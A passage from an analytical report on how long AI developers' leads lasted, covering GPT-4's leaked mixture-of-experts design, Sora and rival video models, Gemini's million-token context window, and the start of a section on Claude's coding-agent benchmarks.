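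Such predictions let a company test its methods on small models, with little compute. OpenAI called the software and training methods that made this possible a core component of the project, and it kept them secret. Rivals learned that the curve still held at GPT-4's scale but had to build their own training system. If any secret slowed them down, it was probably this system.

### The leaked design

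Other parts of GPT-4's method did not stay secret for long. Seven weeks before OpenAI released the model, Patel (2023) promised in *The AI Brick Wall* to reveal which techniques it would use. In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz said publicly that GPT-4 consisted of eight models of 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the PyTorch software project who worked at Meta, replied that he might have heard the same, and guessed that people were sharing such information privately but did not want to say it aloud. At least one engineer at a rival company had apparently heard about the design before the public did.

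On July 10, Patel and Wong (2023) published a fuller account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. They argued that OpenAI kept the design closed because others could replicate it, and they expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several other companies to have equally capable models soon. Their detailed findings were for paying subscribers but quickly leaked onto social media. According to the findings, as listed by The Decoder, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts with 111 billion parameters each, and two experts process any given token.

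This is a mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary, or dense, model every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small network chooses which of them to use for each token. Counting the parts that all tokens share, the leaked figures imply about 280 billion active parameters. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token then gives:

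6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

A dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters would have needed more than six times as much. The design also makes the model cheaper to run, because a dense model has to load every parameter from memory for each token it writes. Patel and Wong calculated that even Nvidia's newest servers could not run a dense trillion-parameter model at a comfortable reading speed.

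Google already had the design described in the leak. Its researchers had published a mixture-of-experts layer for language models in 2017, and their Switch Transformer reached 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021. In December 2021, eight months before GPT-4 finished training, they described GLaM, a 1.2-trillion-parameter model that used two experts for each token, as GPT-4 reportedly does. Google trained GLaM with less than a fiftieth of GPT-4's estimated compute, so it had not used the design at anything like OpenAI's scale.

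### Did the leak speed up the rivals?

The July report left other companies little time to use it, although the timing of their releases could suggest that it helped them. Gemini had been in training since at least May, so the report came too late to influence its basic design. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on March 4, and three other companies released models near GPT-4's level within about three weeks of that date. A company that began preparing a new run on July 10 would have had 238 days until March 4. Training and a quick four months of testing would take 215 of those days, leaving about three weeks to turn a news report into a working design.

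The rivals' similar start dates better explain the cluster. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out within a few months of each other and showed every company what was possible, and most companies then needed roughly a year to obtain chips, train a model and test it. Mistral is the most extreme case. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded it in April 2023, and ten months later it released Mistral Large, which used about half of GPT-4's compute and scored five points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Inflection claimed that its model reached 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the compute. Neither model fully matched GPT-4, but a new company could evidently get close without OpenAI's help.

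Selling access to GPT-4 may have revealed more than the leak did. From March 2023, rivals could measure GPT-4's strengths, compare its answers with their own models' and, if they ignored OpenAI's terms, train on its outputs, which is called distillation. Cloutier and colleagues consider distillation one reason that no method stays secret. The developers of the early 2024 models did not describe their training data, so it is unknown how much distillation contributed to those models.

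The best comparison is GPT-3, whose public lead lasted at least 14 months even though OpenAI published its method. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's method, and that lead lasted about 12 months. Secrecy may still have slowed rivals by a few months, because they had much more money and much less doubt in 2023 than in 2020 and should have caught up considerably faster. But obtaining chips, training and testing account for most of the year, which leaves little room for a large effect of secrecy.

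### Open-weight models

Models that anyone could download took about 16 months to match GPT-4. Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, which scores 128.99 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on July 23, 2024, 497 days after GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released on June 7, had already come within half a point of GPT-4. It was trained with about a seventh of GPT-4's compute, so by then better data and training methods had replaced much of the compute GPT-4 had needed.

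Cloutier and colleagues also pick Llama 3.1-405B as the model that closed the gap, but they measure the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper OpenAI model, rather than GPT-4. On their average of normalised scores from four benchmarks, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2-70B scored 39.9. Llama 3.1-405B, with 86, was the first open model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, Llama 2-70B was already level with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Epoch AI's figures are probably the better guide here, because four benchmarks are a narrow basis for a general ranking.

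OpenAI also made it easier for rivals to catch up. Cloutier and colleagues note that it built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, its main model from May 2024, to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than much more capable. GPT-4o scores only three points above the original GPT-4, so the score rivals had to match barely rose in 14 months.

Meta's model is also the clearest evidence about the leaked design. Meta chose a dense model over a mixture-of-experts one because it expected training to be more stable. It used almost twice GPT-4's estimated compute, and about 47 times what it had used for Llama 2-70B a year earlier. In July 2024 Meta published a long paper on how it had built the model, so anyone could read how to train a model at GPT-4's level, although few could afford the 16,000 H100 chips Meta had used.

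## Sora's lead in video generation, 2024

On February 15, 2024, OpenAI announced Sora, a model that turns a written description into a video. OpenAI outlined Sora's design, which it had not done for GPT-4, but let very few people use the model for almost ten months. By then several rivals had released video generators, and at least one was probably about as good as the version of Sora announced in February.

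### What OpenAI showed

Sora could generate up to a minute of video, at resolutions up to 1920 by 1080 pixels. OpenAI's technical report on the model, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), gives four seconds at 256 by 256 pixels as an example of the standard size in earlier projects. Sora's longest videos were 15 times as long, and its largest frames had about 32 times as many pixels.

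The bigger advance was consistency. In long generated videos, objects tended to change shape or disappear. Sora could often keep a person or animal the same after something passed in front of it, or after it left the frame and came back. It could also show the same character in several shots. It still made obvious mistakes, such as glass that did not shatter properly. OpenAI warned on its announcement page, *Sora*, that a person might bite a cookie and leave no bite mark.

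Fortune (2024) reported that Sora's clips surpassed anything from competitors such as Runway and ModelScope, and The Decoder compared the announcement to "a GPT-4 moment for video generation". But both were judging clips OpenAI had picked. Only red teamers, who test a model for harmful uses, and some artists and filmmakers could try Sora.

### Noise, patches and a transformer

Sora is a diffusion model. In training, the developer adds random noise to videos, and the network learns to recover the clean version. To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the user's text. Meta and the open-source Open-Sora project, which both built similar models later, used a version of this method called flow matching. Apart from small details, it mixes a video x with noise ε:

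x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

The mixture is the original video at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The network takes the mixture as input and predicts x − ε, the direction from the noise to the video. OpenAI did not disclose exactly which version of diffusion it used.

A separate network first compresses the video in space and time, because working directly on pixels would take far too much computation. Sora then cuts the compressed video into small blocks called spacetime patches, which serve as its tokens. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and GPT-4, processes all the tokens together, so it can relate a face in the first second to the same face in the fifth. A decoder then turns the cleaned-up patches back into pixels.

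OpenAI did not publish how much it compressed its videos, but *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) gives typical figures. Suppose the first network shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and time by a factor of four, and each patch covers a two-by-two square of the result. One token then stands for 16 by 16 pixels over four frames. A five-second clip at 768 by 768 pixels and 24 frames a second has about 33 compressed frames, which gives:

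(768 / 16)² × 33 ≈ 76,000 tokens

A minute of video would need about 12 times as many tokens, or more than 900,000. If the transformer compares every token with every other, the number of comparisons grows by a factor of 144. This is why long videos take so much more computation than short ones.

Patches also let OpenAI train on videos of any length and shape instead of cropping them all to the same square. A comparison model trained on square crops sometimes generated videos with the main subject partly out of view. OpenAI had another model write detailed captions for the training videos so that Sora would follow instructions more closely.

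### What was already public

Sora's central idea was 14 months old when OpenAI announced the model. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) replaced the U-Net, the network that most diffusion models then used, with a transformer working on patches of compressed images. Image quality kept improving as they gave the transformer more computation, and their largest model set a record on a standard image benchmark. William Peebles later joined OpenAI and became one of Sora's developers.

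OpenAI's report also cites published work for Sora's other main parts, including the compression, patches, captions and training on mixed shapes. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* notes that researchers had already used transformers for video, diffusion for video, and diffusion transformers for images. Sora was an early diffusion transformer for video, but another group had published one called Latte in January 2024. OpenAI's main addition seems to have been scale, since its report shows sample videos improving markedly as training compute increases.

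OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and implementation details. PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora AI Video Generator Arrives* (2024) reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, would say only that OpenAI had used publicly available data, and that the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, also avoided the question of what the training data was. In December OpenAI added that it had used material from commercial partners and feedback from people, but gave no amounts.

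Rivals knew the general method from the day OpenAI announced Sora, and most of them could have worked it out earlier. They did not know how large a model they needed or how OpenAI had selected its data.

### The rivals of 2024

| Model | Developer | Announced | First access for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | OpenAI | February 15 | December 9, up to 20 seconds |
| Veo | Google | May | none at first |
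| Kling | Kuaishou | June 6 | June, five-second clips, with a waiting list |
| Dream Machine | Luma AI | June 12 | June 12, five-second clips |
| Gen-3 Alpha | Runway | June | mid-2024, clips of up to ten seconds |
| Movie Gen | Meta | October 4 | none at first |
| Veo 2 | Google | December 16 | December, with a waiting list |

TechNode's *Kuaishou unveils Sora-like model, claims it can generate two-minute videos* (2024) describes Kling, a model from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, as using "Sora-similar technology". Kuaishou claimed that Kling could make two-minute videos at 1080p. Yang (2024), a reporter for MIT Technology Review, tried it within two weeks of the launch with several prompts from OpenAI's demonstrations. The videos followed the prompts fairly well and the physics looked right, but they were grainy and stopped after five seconds.

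Reviewers disagreed about whether Kling had caught up with Sora. TechRadar's *The TikTok of AI video?* judged from Kuaishou's clips that Kling was at least as capable as Sora, while Maginative's *Kuaishou Unveils Kling* still put Sora first. The Decoder's *Runway Gen-3 Alpha new video model closes gap with OpenAI's Sora* was similarly favorable to Runway's model. None of these reviewers could test Sora with their own prompts.

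Yang pointed out that comparing first attempts from Kling with OpenAI's hand-picked clips was unfair to Kling. The bias can be large. Suppose two models are equally good, but one developer shows the best of 20 attempts and the other shows its first. Each of the 21 videos is equally likely to be the best, so the developer that selects will have the better clip 95% of the time. If the other developer shows the best of five instead, the figure is still 80%.

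### Meta's test against Sora

The most careful comparison comes from Meta's *Movie Gen* (2024), which describes a 30-billion-parameter model that makes videos of up to 16 seconds. Human judges compared its videos with other developers' videos in pairs. For overall quality, three judges voted on each pair and the majority decided. Meta reported a net win rate, the percentage of comparisons Movie Gen won minus the percentage it lost.

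For Kling 1.5, Runway and Luma, the team ran its own set of 1,003 prompts and used the resulting videos without selecting among them. It could not do this with Sora, so it took 158 videos and their prompts from OpenAI's website, generated five videos of its own for each prompt, and picked the best of the five by hand. It then matched the videos' resolution and length so that judges would not prefer one just for being sharper or longer.

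| Movie Gen's net win rate against | Overall quality | Frame consistency | Following the prompt | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luma | 60.6 | 42.1 | 12.2 | 61.8 |
| Runway Gen-3 | 35.0 | 33.1 | 10.5 | 48.5 |
| Sora | 8.2 | 8.2 | 17.7 | 11.6 |
| Kling 1.5 | 3.9 | 13.5 | −2.0 | 37.1 |

A net win rate of 8.2% on 158 videos means that Movie Gen won 13 more comparisons than it lost. Meta's team repeated some of its tests to measure how much the judges' verdicts varied, and on that basis called the win moderate rather than significant. Even that may overstate the result, because the repeats used the same prompts and so did not measure how much results vary between prompts. With only 158 comparisons and few ties, the standard error is about eight percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a small loss to a clear win.

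The selection probably favored Sora. OpenAI had chosen both the prompts and the clips, perhaps from far more than five attempts, and Meta had to use prompts that suited its competitor. But Meta was testing its own model and chose its entries by hand. The comparison also left out Sora's most unusual ability, making longer videos, because Meta trimmed each pair to the same length and Movie Gen's videos lasted less than 11 seconds. Most of OpenAI's clips were only about ten seconds long, though. On short videos, Movie Gen was probably at least as good as the Sora of February 2024.

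Kling 1.5 nearly matched Movie Gen on overall quality, so it was probably close to Sora too. Meta's team collected Kling's videos on September 25, by which time the public had access to a model of roughly that standard. Runway's and Luma's models did much worse against Movie Gen. This ranking is rough because the prompts and selection rules differed, but it suggests that the reviewers who saw the gap closing in June were a few months early.

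### How long the lead lasted

| How to count | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, first Kling | February 15, 2024 | June 6, 2024 | 112 days |
| Announcement, Kling 1.5 | February 15, 2024 | by September 25, 2024 | at most 223 days |
| Announcement, Movie Gen | February 15, 2024 | October 4, 2024 | 232 days |
| Announcement, Veo 2 | February 15, 2024 | December 16, 2024 | 305 days |
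| Public availability, Kling 1.5 | December 9, 2024 | by September 25, 2024 | none; OpenAI was at least 75 days behind |

The best estimate of Sora's lead is seven to eight months from its announcement. If Meta's test is rejected and the lead is counted until Veo 2, it is still only ten months. Google reported that human judges preferred Veo 2's videos from Meta's prompts to those from the version of Sora that OpenAI had just released. Measured by availability, OpenAI never led, because people could use Kling 1.5 before they could use Sora.

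OpenAI has not published the date when Sora first worked. Sora's internal lead over Kling 1.5 would have reached a year only if the model had achieved the quality shown in February 2024 by September 2023, about five months before OpenAI announced it. That is possible, but OpenAI said in February that it was sharing its progress early.

It is also hard to rule out that Sora led for a year in generating minute-long videos. Google's first Veo was supposed to generate videos longer than a minute, according to nss magazine's *How Kling beat Sora in the AI race*. Kuaishou claimed Kling could generate two-minute videos, but Yang could get only five seconds from it. No independent test compared long videos from these models with Sora's. But OpenAI's customers could not make minute-long videos with Sora, because the released version stopped at 20 seconds.

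### Why OpenAI waited ten months

OpenAI had said from the start that it would take several safety steps before putting Sora in a product, and its *Sora System Card* (2024) describes them. Outside testers in nine countries tried Sora from September to December 2024 and examined more than 15,000 videos. They found, for example, that medical or science-fiction settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added new ones. More than 300 artists and other early users made over 500,000 requests during the nine months before release, and OpenAI used this experience to adjust its rules.

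This work was substantial, but the testers did not get the product until seven months after the announcement. An earlier round of testing had used a model without the product's safeguards. OpenAI may have been building those safeguards all along, but it was also trying to make the model cheaper and faster. In December it released Sora Turbo, a new version that OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) describes as significantly faster than the February one. OpenAI said it was still working to make the technology affordable for everyone.

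The product's limits also suggest that cost contributed to the delay. Subscribers paying $20 a month could make up to 50 low-resolution videos, while higher resolutions and longer videos required a $200 plan. A 20-second video has a third as many tokens as a minute-long one and may need only a ninth as many comparisons between tokens. Cost seems to explain more of the delay than safety testing does, though OpenAI's statements don't show exactly how much each contributed.

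If the February model was too expensive to sell, its announcement makes OpenAI's practical lead look larger than it was. Luma and Kuaishou started with five-second clips, which are much cheaper to generate, and improved their models while people were using them.

### What it cost to imitate Sora

The company HPC-AI Tech released the first version of Open-Sora in March 2024, within about six weeks of OpenAI's announcement of Sora. Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Sora*, report that by June they had reproduced nearly all the techniques OpenAI had named. Their model could make videos of up to 16 seconds at 720p. They trained it on 30 million clips from public sources, using about 35,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $70,000 at $2 an hour.

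Reproducing the techniques did not reproduce the quality. On VBench, an automated benchmark for short videos, the June version was 4.52 percentage points behind Sora. Open-Sora 2.0, which followed in March 2025, reduced the gap to 0.69 points. The team put the cost of one full training run at just under $200,000:

| Stage | Chip-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text to video, low resolution | 2,240 | $107,500 |
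| Adding images as a starting point, low resolution | 384 | $18,400 |
| The same task at high resolution | 1,536 | $73,700 |
| Total | 4,160 | $199,600 |

The team spent most of the budget training on low-resolution videos, because the model could learn motion from them cheaply and training at the higher resolution was 40 times slower. It also saved a great deal of money by starting from FLUX, an existing image model with 11 billion parameters. The $200,000 excludes staff, data collection, failed experiments and the training of FLUX. The team estimates that Movie Gen and a similar Chinese model cost five to ten times as much, or roughly $1 million to $2 million per run.

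The near-tie on VBench probably overstates how good Open-Sora was. Its videos lasted only five seconds, and Meta's team had found that existing automated measures were poor at measuring video quality. Open-Sora's developers also ran a blind test in which ten professional judges compared videos from 100 prompts, with one attempt per model. Their model did well against Runway's and Luma's, but the test did not include Sora.

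Even so, these sums are small for a large company. A $2 million training run would cost about a thirtieth as much as GPT-4's reportedly did. Kuaishou, Meta and Google could easily afford that, and each had access to huge amounts of video, although Kuaishou said it had trained Kling on public data from the internet. The first version of Kling came out so soon after OpenAI announced Sora that Kuaishou had probably already started work on it. Neither secrecy nor computing power could protect OpenAI's lead for long, because the method was largely public and the cost was modest. The shared design has since become standard, and *Generative Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists diffusion transformers among the dominant families of models.

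### Video with sound, and the end of Sora

Google made the next clear advance on May 20, 2025, when it announced Veo 3, which generates speech, sound effects and music together with the picture. Meta's Movie Gen had already included a separate model that could add sound effects and music to a video, so Google's lead was clearest in speech. OpenAI released Sora 2, which also generates synchronized sound, on September 30. If that counts as a match, Veo 3's lead lasted 133 days. Google released an improved version, Veo 3.1, about two weeks later, so Sora 2 had little time to build a long lead.

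OpenAI launched Sora 2 with a social app for sharing videos. The app passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT reportedly had, but had dropped out of the 100 most popular iPhone apps in the United States by January 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026). AP (2026) reported that it had also alarmed Hollywood. On March 24, OpenAI announced that it would close the app and stop selling access to the model.

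Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to focus on business products, and that Sora used significant computing power while the company faced growing competition from Anthropic and Google. The website and app closed on April 26, less than 17 months after Sora first opened to the public. A spokesperson told Engadget that the research team would keep simulating the physical world, but for robots (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026).

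## Gemini's million-token context window, 2024 to 2025

On February 15, 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that could take in a million tokens at once. At the time, OpenAI's best model accepted 128,000 tokens, and Google's previous model accepted only 32,000. OpenAI first offered a million tokens 14 months later, and Anthropic followed four months after that. Smaller developers had models with the same limit much sooner, so the length of Google's lead depends mostly on how well a model must use a long input to count as matching Gemini.

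*Our next-generation model* (Pichai and Hassabis) equates a million tokens with more than 700,000 words, an hour of video or 11 hours of audio. In one demonstration, Google put a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, into the prompt. Gemini then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same book. At first, Google offered the full window only in a private preview (Google, 2024).

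### Why long inputs are expensive

As with Sora's long videos, much of the computation goes to attention, the step in which a transformer compares tokens with one another. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length, so a million tokens require almost 1,000 times as many as 32,000 tokens. *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which describes long-context models from Alibaba, reports that attention can take up more than 90% of a model's processing time at a million tokens.

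Memory is the other problem. In each layer, every token gets a key, which helps later tokens judge whether it is relevant, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. The model stores these so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word it writes. They take up:

memory = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Google has not published Gemini's dimensions, but *MiniMax-01* (2025) gives those of MiniMax-Text-01, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. It has 80 layers and eight key-value heads per layer, with 128 numbers per head. Assume two bytes per number and ordinary attention in every layer. A million tokens would then need:

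2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 1,000,000 ≈ 328 GB

MiniMax wanted to process a million tokens on one machine with eight chips and 640 GB of memory. Its model's 456 billion parameters fill 456 GB at one byte each, and a single million-token prompt would need another 328 GB. The total, 784 GB, would exceed the machine's memory.

MiniMax solved this by using ordinary attention in only one of every eight layers. The other layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a separate key and value for each token. This cuts the stored keys and values to about 41 GB, so everything fits in memory. A fixed-size summary can't preserve every detail of a long text, which is a reason to keep some ordinary layers.

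### Ring attention

Four months before Google's announcement, Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel (2023) at Berkeley published *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*, which describes a way to keep ordinary attention and spread the work over many chips. The chips are arranged in a ring, and each one gets a block of the input. Each chip compares the tokens in its own block, then passes its keys and values to the next chip while receiving those of the previous one, until every block's keys and values have gone round the ring. The result is the same as with ordinary attention, because a chip can combine the partial results in any order. With 32 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the method could train a 7-billion-parameter model on inputs of about four million tokens, 32 times the previous limit.

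Ring attention doesn't reduce the number of comparisons, so a longer input still needs more chips or more time. It also needs fast connections, since a chip has to wait if the next block arrives late. For a block of c tokens with d numbers per vector, the comparisons take 4dc² operations, and the chip must transfer 4cd bytes. If it performs F operations per second and its connection carries B bytes per second, it avoids waiting when:

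4dc² / F ≥ 4cd / B, which simplifies to c ≥ F / B

F / B is about 1,000 tokens for Google's TPU v4 and about 25,000 for A100s in different servers linked by a standard InfiniBand network. Liu and colleagues calculate that each chip needs six times that many tokens, or about 6,200 for the TPU and 150,000 for the A100. Google could therefore divide a million-token input among about 160 TPUs without delays, while a rival using A100s in separate servers could divide it among only six. A100s inside the same server have much faster links and do as well as TPUs. Google has not said whether Gemini uses ring attention, but its chips were well suited to it.

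### Finding one fact and harder tests

The usual way to test a long context window is to hide one sentence in a long text and ask the model to find it. Gemini 1.5 Pro found the sentence 99% of the time in inputs of up to a million tokens. But the test is easy, and some models that pass it can do little else with a long input.

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combines 13 tasks with adjustable input length. In some, the model must find one fact among many similar ones, or several facts at once. In another, statements such as "X1 = 12345" and "X2 = X1" are scattered through the text, and the model must list every variable equal to 12345. In others, it must identify the most common words, or answer questions using a few relevant paragraphs among many irrelevant ones. The pass mark is 85.6%, the score of a small model, Llama 2-7B, on inputs of 4,000 tokens.

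All the models in this table accept a million tokens:

| Model | Developer | RULER at 128,000 tokens | RULER at a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 94.4% | 85.0% (later version) |
| Large World Model | Berkeley | 65.0% | none |
| Llama 3-70B, extended | Gradient AI | 72.1% | none |
| GLM4-9B | Zhipu AI | 83.1% | none |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | Alibaba | 84.5% | none |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | MiniMax | 94.7% | 91.0% |

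RULER's tasks are artificial, and Hsieh and colleagues warn against preferring it to more realistic tests. It is still much better than single-fact retrieval at distinguishing models that can use a long input from those that only accept one.

### Who matched Gemini, and when

The Large World Model, which came out in the same month as Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched the length of Gemini's context window but could not use it as well. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *World Model on Million-Length Video And Language With Blockwise RingAttention*, used ring attention and TPUs lent by Google to extend the open model Llama 2-7B to a million tokens, and released the model and the training method. The model found single facts almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to between 67% and 69% when it had to retrieve two facts from a million tokens. It scored 35% on the MMLU exams, against 86.4% for GPT-4, and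 scored below RULER's pass mark even at 4,000 tokens.

The next models came closer to Gemini. GLM4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model from 2024, did slightly better than GPT-4 on RULER at 128,000 tokens. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Turbo, which customers could use online but not download, found a number hidden in a million tokens every time, according to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Both models still scored about ten points below Gemini on RULER at 128,000 tokens.

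MiniMax-Text-01 was probably the first model to really match Gemini at a million tokens. In January 2025, MiniMax reported that it beat a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro by six points on RULER at that length, where Gemini fell just below the pass mark. MiniMax ran this comparison itself, and such tests can be unreliable. At 256,000 tokens, MiniMax measured 91.6% for Gemini, but *Jamba-1.5* (2024), a paper from the Israeli company AI21, reports only 65.1% for an earlier version. AI21 suspected that Google's updates had made Gemini worse. Differences in how the two companies ran the test could also explain part of the gap.

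Gemini still outscored MiniMax-Text-01 in Google's own translation demonstration, by 57.9 to 51.6 when translating from English into Kalamang with the whole grammar book in the prompt. But the book takes up only about 133,000 tokens, so the result is weak evidence of how the models compare at a million tokens. MiniMax's model also could not process hours of audio or video.

| Model | Date | Time since Gemini 1.5 Pro | What the developer offered |
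|---|---|---|---|
| Large World Model | February 2024 | same month | open weights, weak on harder tests |
| Claude 3 | March 4, 2024 | 18 days | a million tokens, for selected customers at most |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | 11 months | open weights, ahead of Gemini on RULER |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | 424 days | open to all developers |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 12, 2025 | 544 days | public test version |

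Measured by actual use of a million tokens, Google's lead lasted about 11 months. It lasted well over a year if the count starts from Google's private preview and includes only general releases from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google opened the full window to more developers during spring 2024, so its lead over OpenAI in general availability was close to a year.

GPT-4.1 seems to have matched the original Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that the model found a single fact anywhere in a million tokens. It also scored 72.0% on questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes, against 67.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro in Liu and Yan's paper. On harder tasks, its accuracy fell as inputs grew longer. In one test, the model had to retrieve the reply to one of two nearly identical requests hidden in a long conversation, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% at 128,000 tokens to 46.3%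 at a million. In another, it had to follow links through a large network, and its accuracy dropped from 61.7% on inputs below 128,000 tokens to 19.0% on longer ones.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic took longer

Anthropic apparently could have offered a million-token window much earlier than it did. *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's statement from March 2024 that all three Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens. Anthropic set the normal limit at 200,000 and said it might allow selected customers more. It made the longer window generally available 526 days later. The statement doesn't show how well Claude 3 used such long inputs, so Anthropic may have spent some of that time improving quality, but it clearly already knew how to process a million tokens.

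Google's TPU chips and serving systems may have made it easier to make the million-token window generally available. However, Gartenberg (2024) reports in *What is a long context window?* that even Google found the full window computationally intensive and was still trying to make it faster. MiniMax later did the same without TPUs, using Nvidia's H800 and H20, two chips made for the Chinese market. Better hardware probably helped Google offer the window early, but it wasn't essential.

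Long texts for training were also hard to get. Yang and colleagues explain that a model can usually predict the next word of a natural text from the words just before it, so it learns little about connections between distant parts of the text. Alibaba added artificial exercises, such as putting shuffled paragraphs back in order. It also trained on progressively longer inputs, which raised its 14-billion-parameter model's RULER score at 128,000 tokens from 37.6% to 87.6%. The Berkeley team had another model write questions about short passages from books, then placed each passage in a much longer text. A university group could do this in early 2024, so OpenAI and Anthropic could too, though they may have needed longer to get good results on harder tasks.

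Price gave companies a stronger reason to wait. Even in 2025, filling GPT-4.1's window cost $2, and the model took about a minute to begin its answer. Twenty questions about the same million tokens would cost $40, or $11.50 with OpenAI's discount for repeated text, not including the charge for the answers. A customer could instead use a search program to pick out the 20,000 most relevant tokens for each question, which would cost four cents per question. This works badly when the answer depends on the whole text, but it is good enough for many tasks.

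Rivals also had reason to doubt that many customers needed a million tokens. Google's own team had planned for 128,000 until the researcher Nikolay Savinov suggested a million as a more ambitious goal. Machel Reid, also on the team, told Gartenberg that his first reaction to the result was to ask what anyone would use it for. *The One and a Half Gemini*, an enthusiastic blog post from that month, points out that a million tokens would be enough for every individual document its author had ever given a language model. Most of those documents presumably fitted into much smaller windows.

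The use for a million-token window was clearer by August 2025, when Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) advertised it for reading whole codebases and for agents that use tools hundreds of times in one task. High cost and uncertain demand seem to explain Anthropic's delay better than technical difficulty. OpenAI's delay is harder to explain because the company has not said when it first had a working million-token model. Google's lead was therefore partly uncontested, like OpenAI Five's, although Google's rivals were competing hard to build better language models in general.

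In its announcement, Google attributed the longer window only to "a series of machine learning innovations" and did not explain how Gemini handles attention or what long texts it was trained on. This secrecy can't have kept Anthropic from accepting a million tokens, since Anthropic could do so 18 days later. It may have helped Google stay ahead in using that many tokens well, because no rival showed a comparable RULER score at that length until MiniMax. MiniMax then published its method in detail, along with the model.

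### Long context in 2026

A million tokens has since become a common limit. MiniMax released an open-weight reasoning model with a million-token window in June 2025 (*MiniMax-M1*, 2025). In March 2026, Anthropic made the same length generally available for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 at the standard price per token. Willison noted that Google still charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts above 200,000 tokens, as did OpenAI for GPT-5.4 prompts above 272,000.

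Context windows at the largest companies have grown much more slowly since Gemini 1.5 than the rate of 30 times a year given in Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*. At that rate, a million tokens in February 2024 would have become 900 million two years later, but Google Cloud's *Long context* still lists a million as Gemini's standard window. Google had tested ten million tokens before the 2024 announcement, and Savinov said at the time that this was already close to the thermal limit of its chips.

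## Claude's lead in coding agents, 2024 to 2026

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and tests, and works through a software task in many steps. Anthropic's Claude models have had a reputation as the best coding agents since 2024, which would make this one of the longest leads of the period. That reputation combines the claims that Claude scored best on benchmarks, that developers preferred it, and that customers spent the most on it. The benchmark scores don't show a year-long lead, because OpenAI took first place three times between December 2024 and November 2025. Claude's popularity with developers seems to have lasted longer, perhaps about two years, but the evidence for it is weaker.

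### How SWE-bench Verified works

Most claims about scores rest on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem starts from a resolved bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the request and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. Hidden tests then run on the changed code, including some that failed on the old code and others that passed. The model solves the problem only if every test now passes.

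A model cannot open files or run tests on its own. It needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. Small details of the harness can matter. In the one Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the editing tool replaces text only if that text occurs exactly once. Otherwise the model gets an error message and can try again, so it is less likely to change the wrong line.

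Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* collects scores for the same models in three different harnesses:

| Model | SWE-Agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.0% | 68.4% | 74.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 74.8% | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 74.2% | 70.4% | 70.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than the Chinese models MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7 in SWE-Agent and OpenHands, but lower than both in mini-SWE-agent. Its score varies by 7.6 points across these three agent scaffolds, which is more than the record score rose between August and November 2025.

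Developers usually report scores from harnesses they choose, and outside testers may get lower scores. On the Princeton HAL team's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 38.0% of the problems, 11 points below Anthropic's own figure. It was still well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which solved 29.8%.

The number of attempts matters too. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

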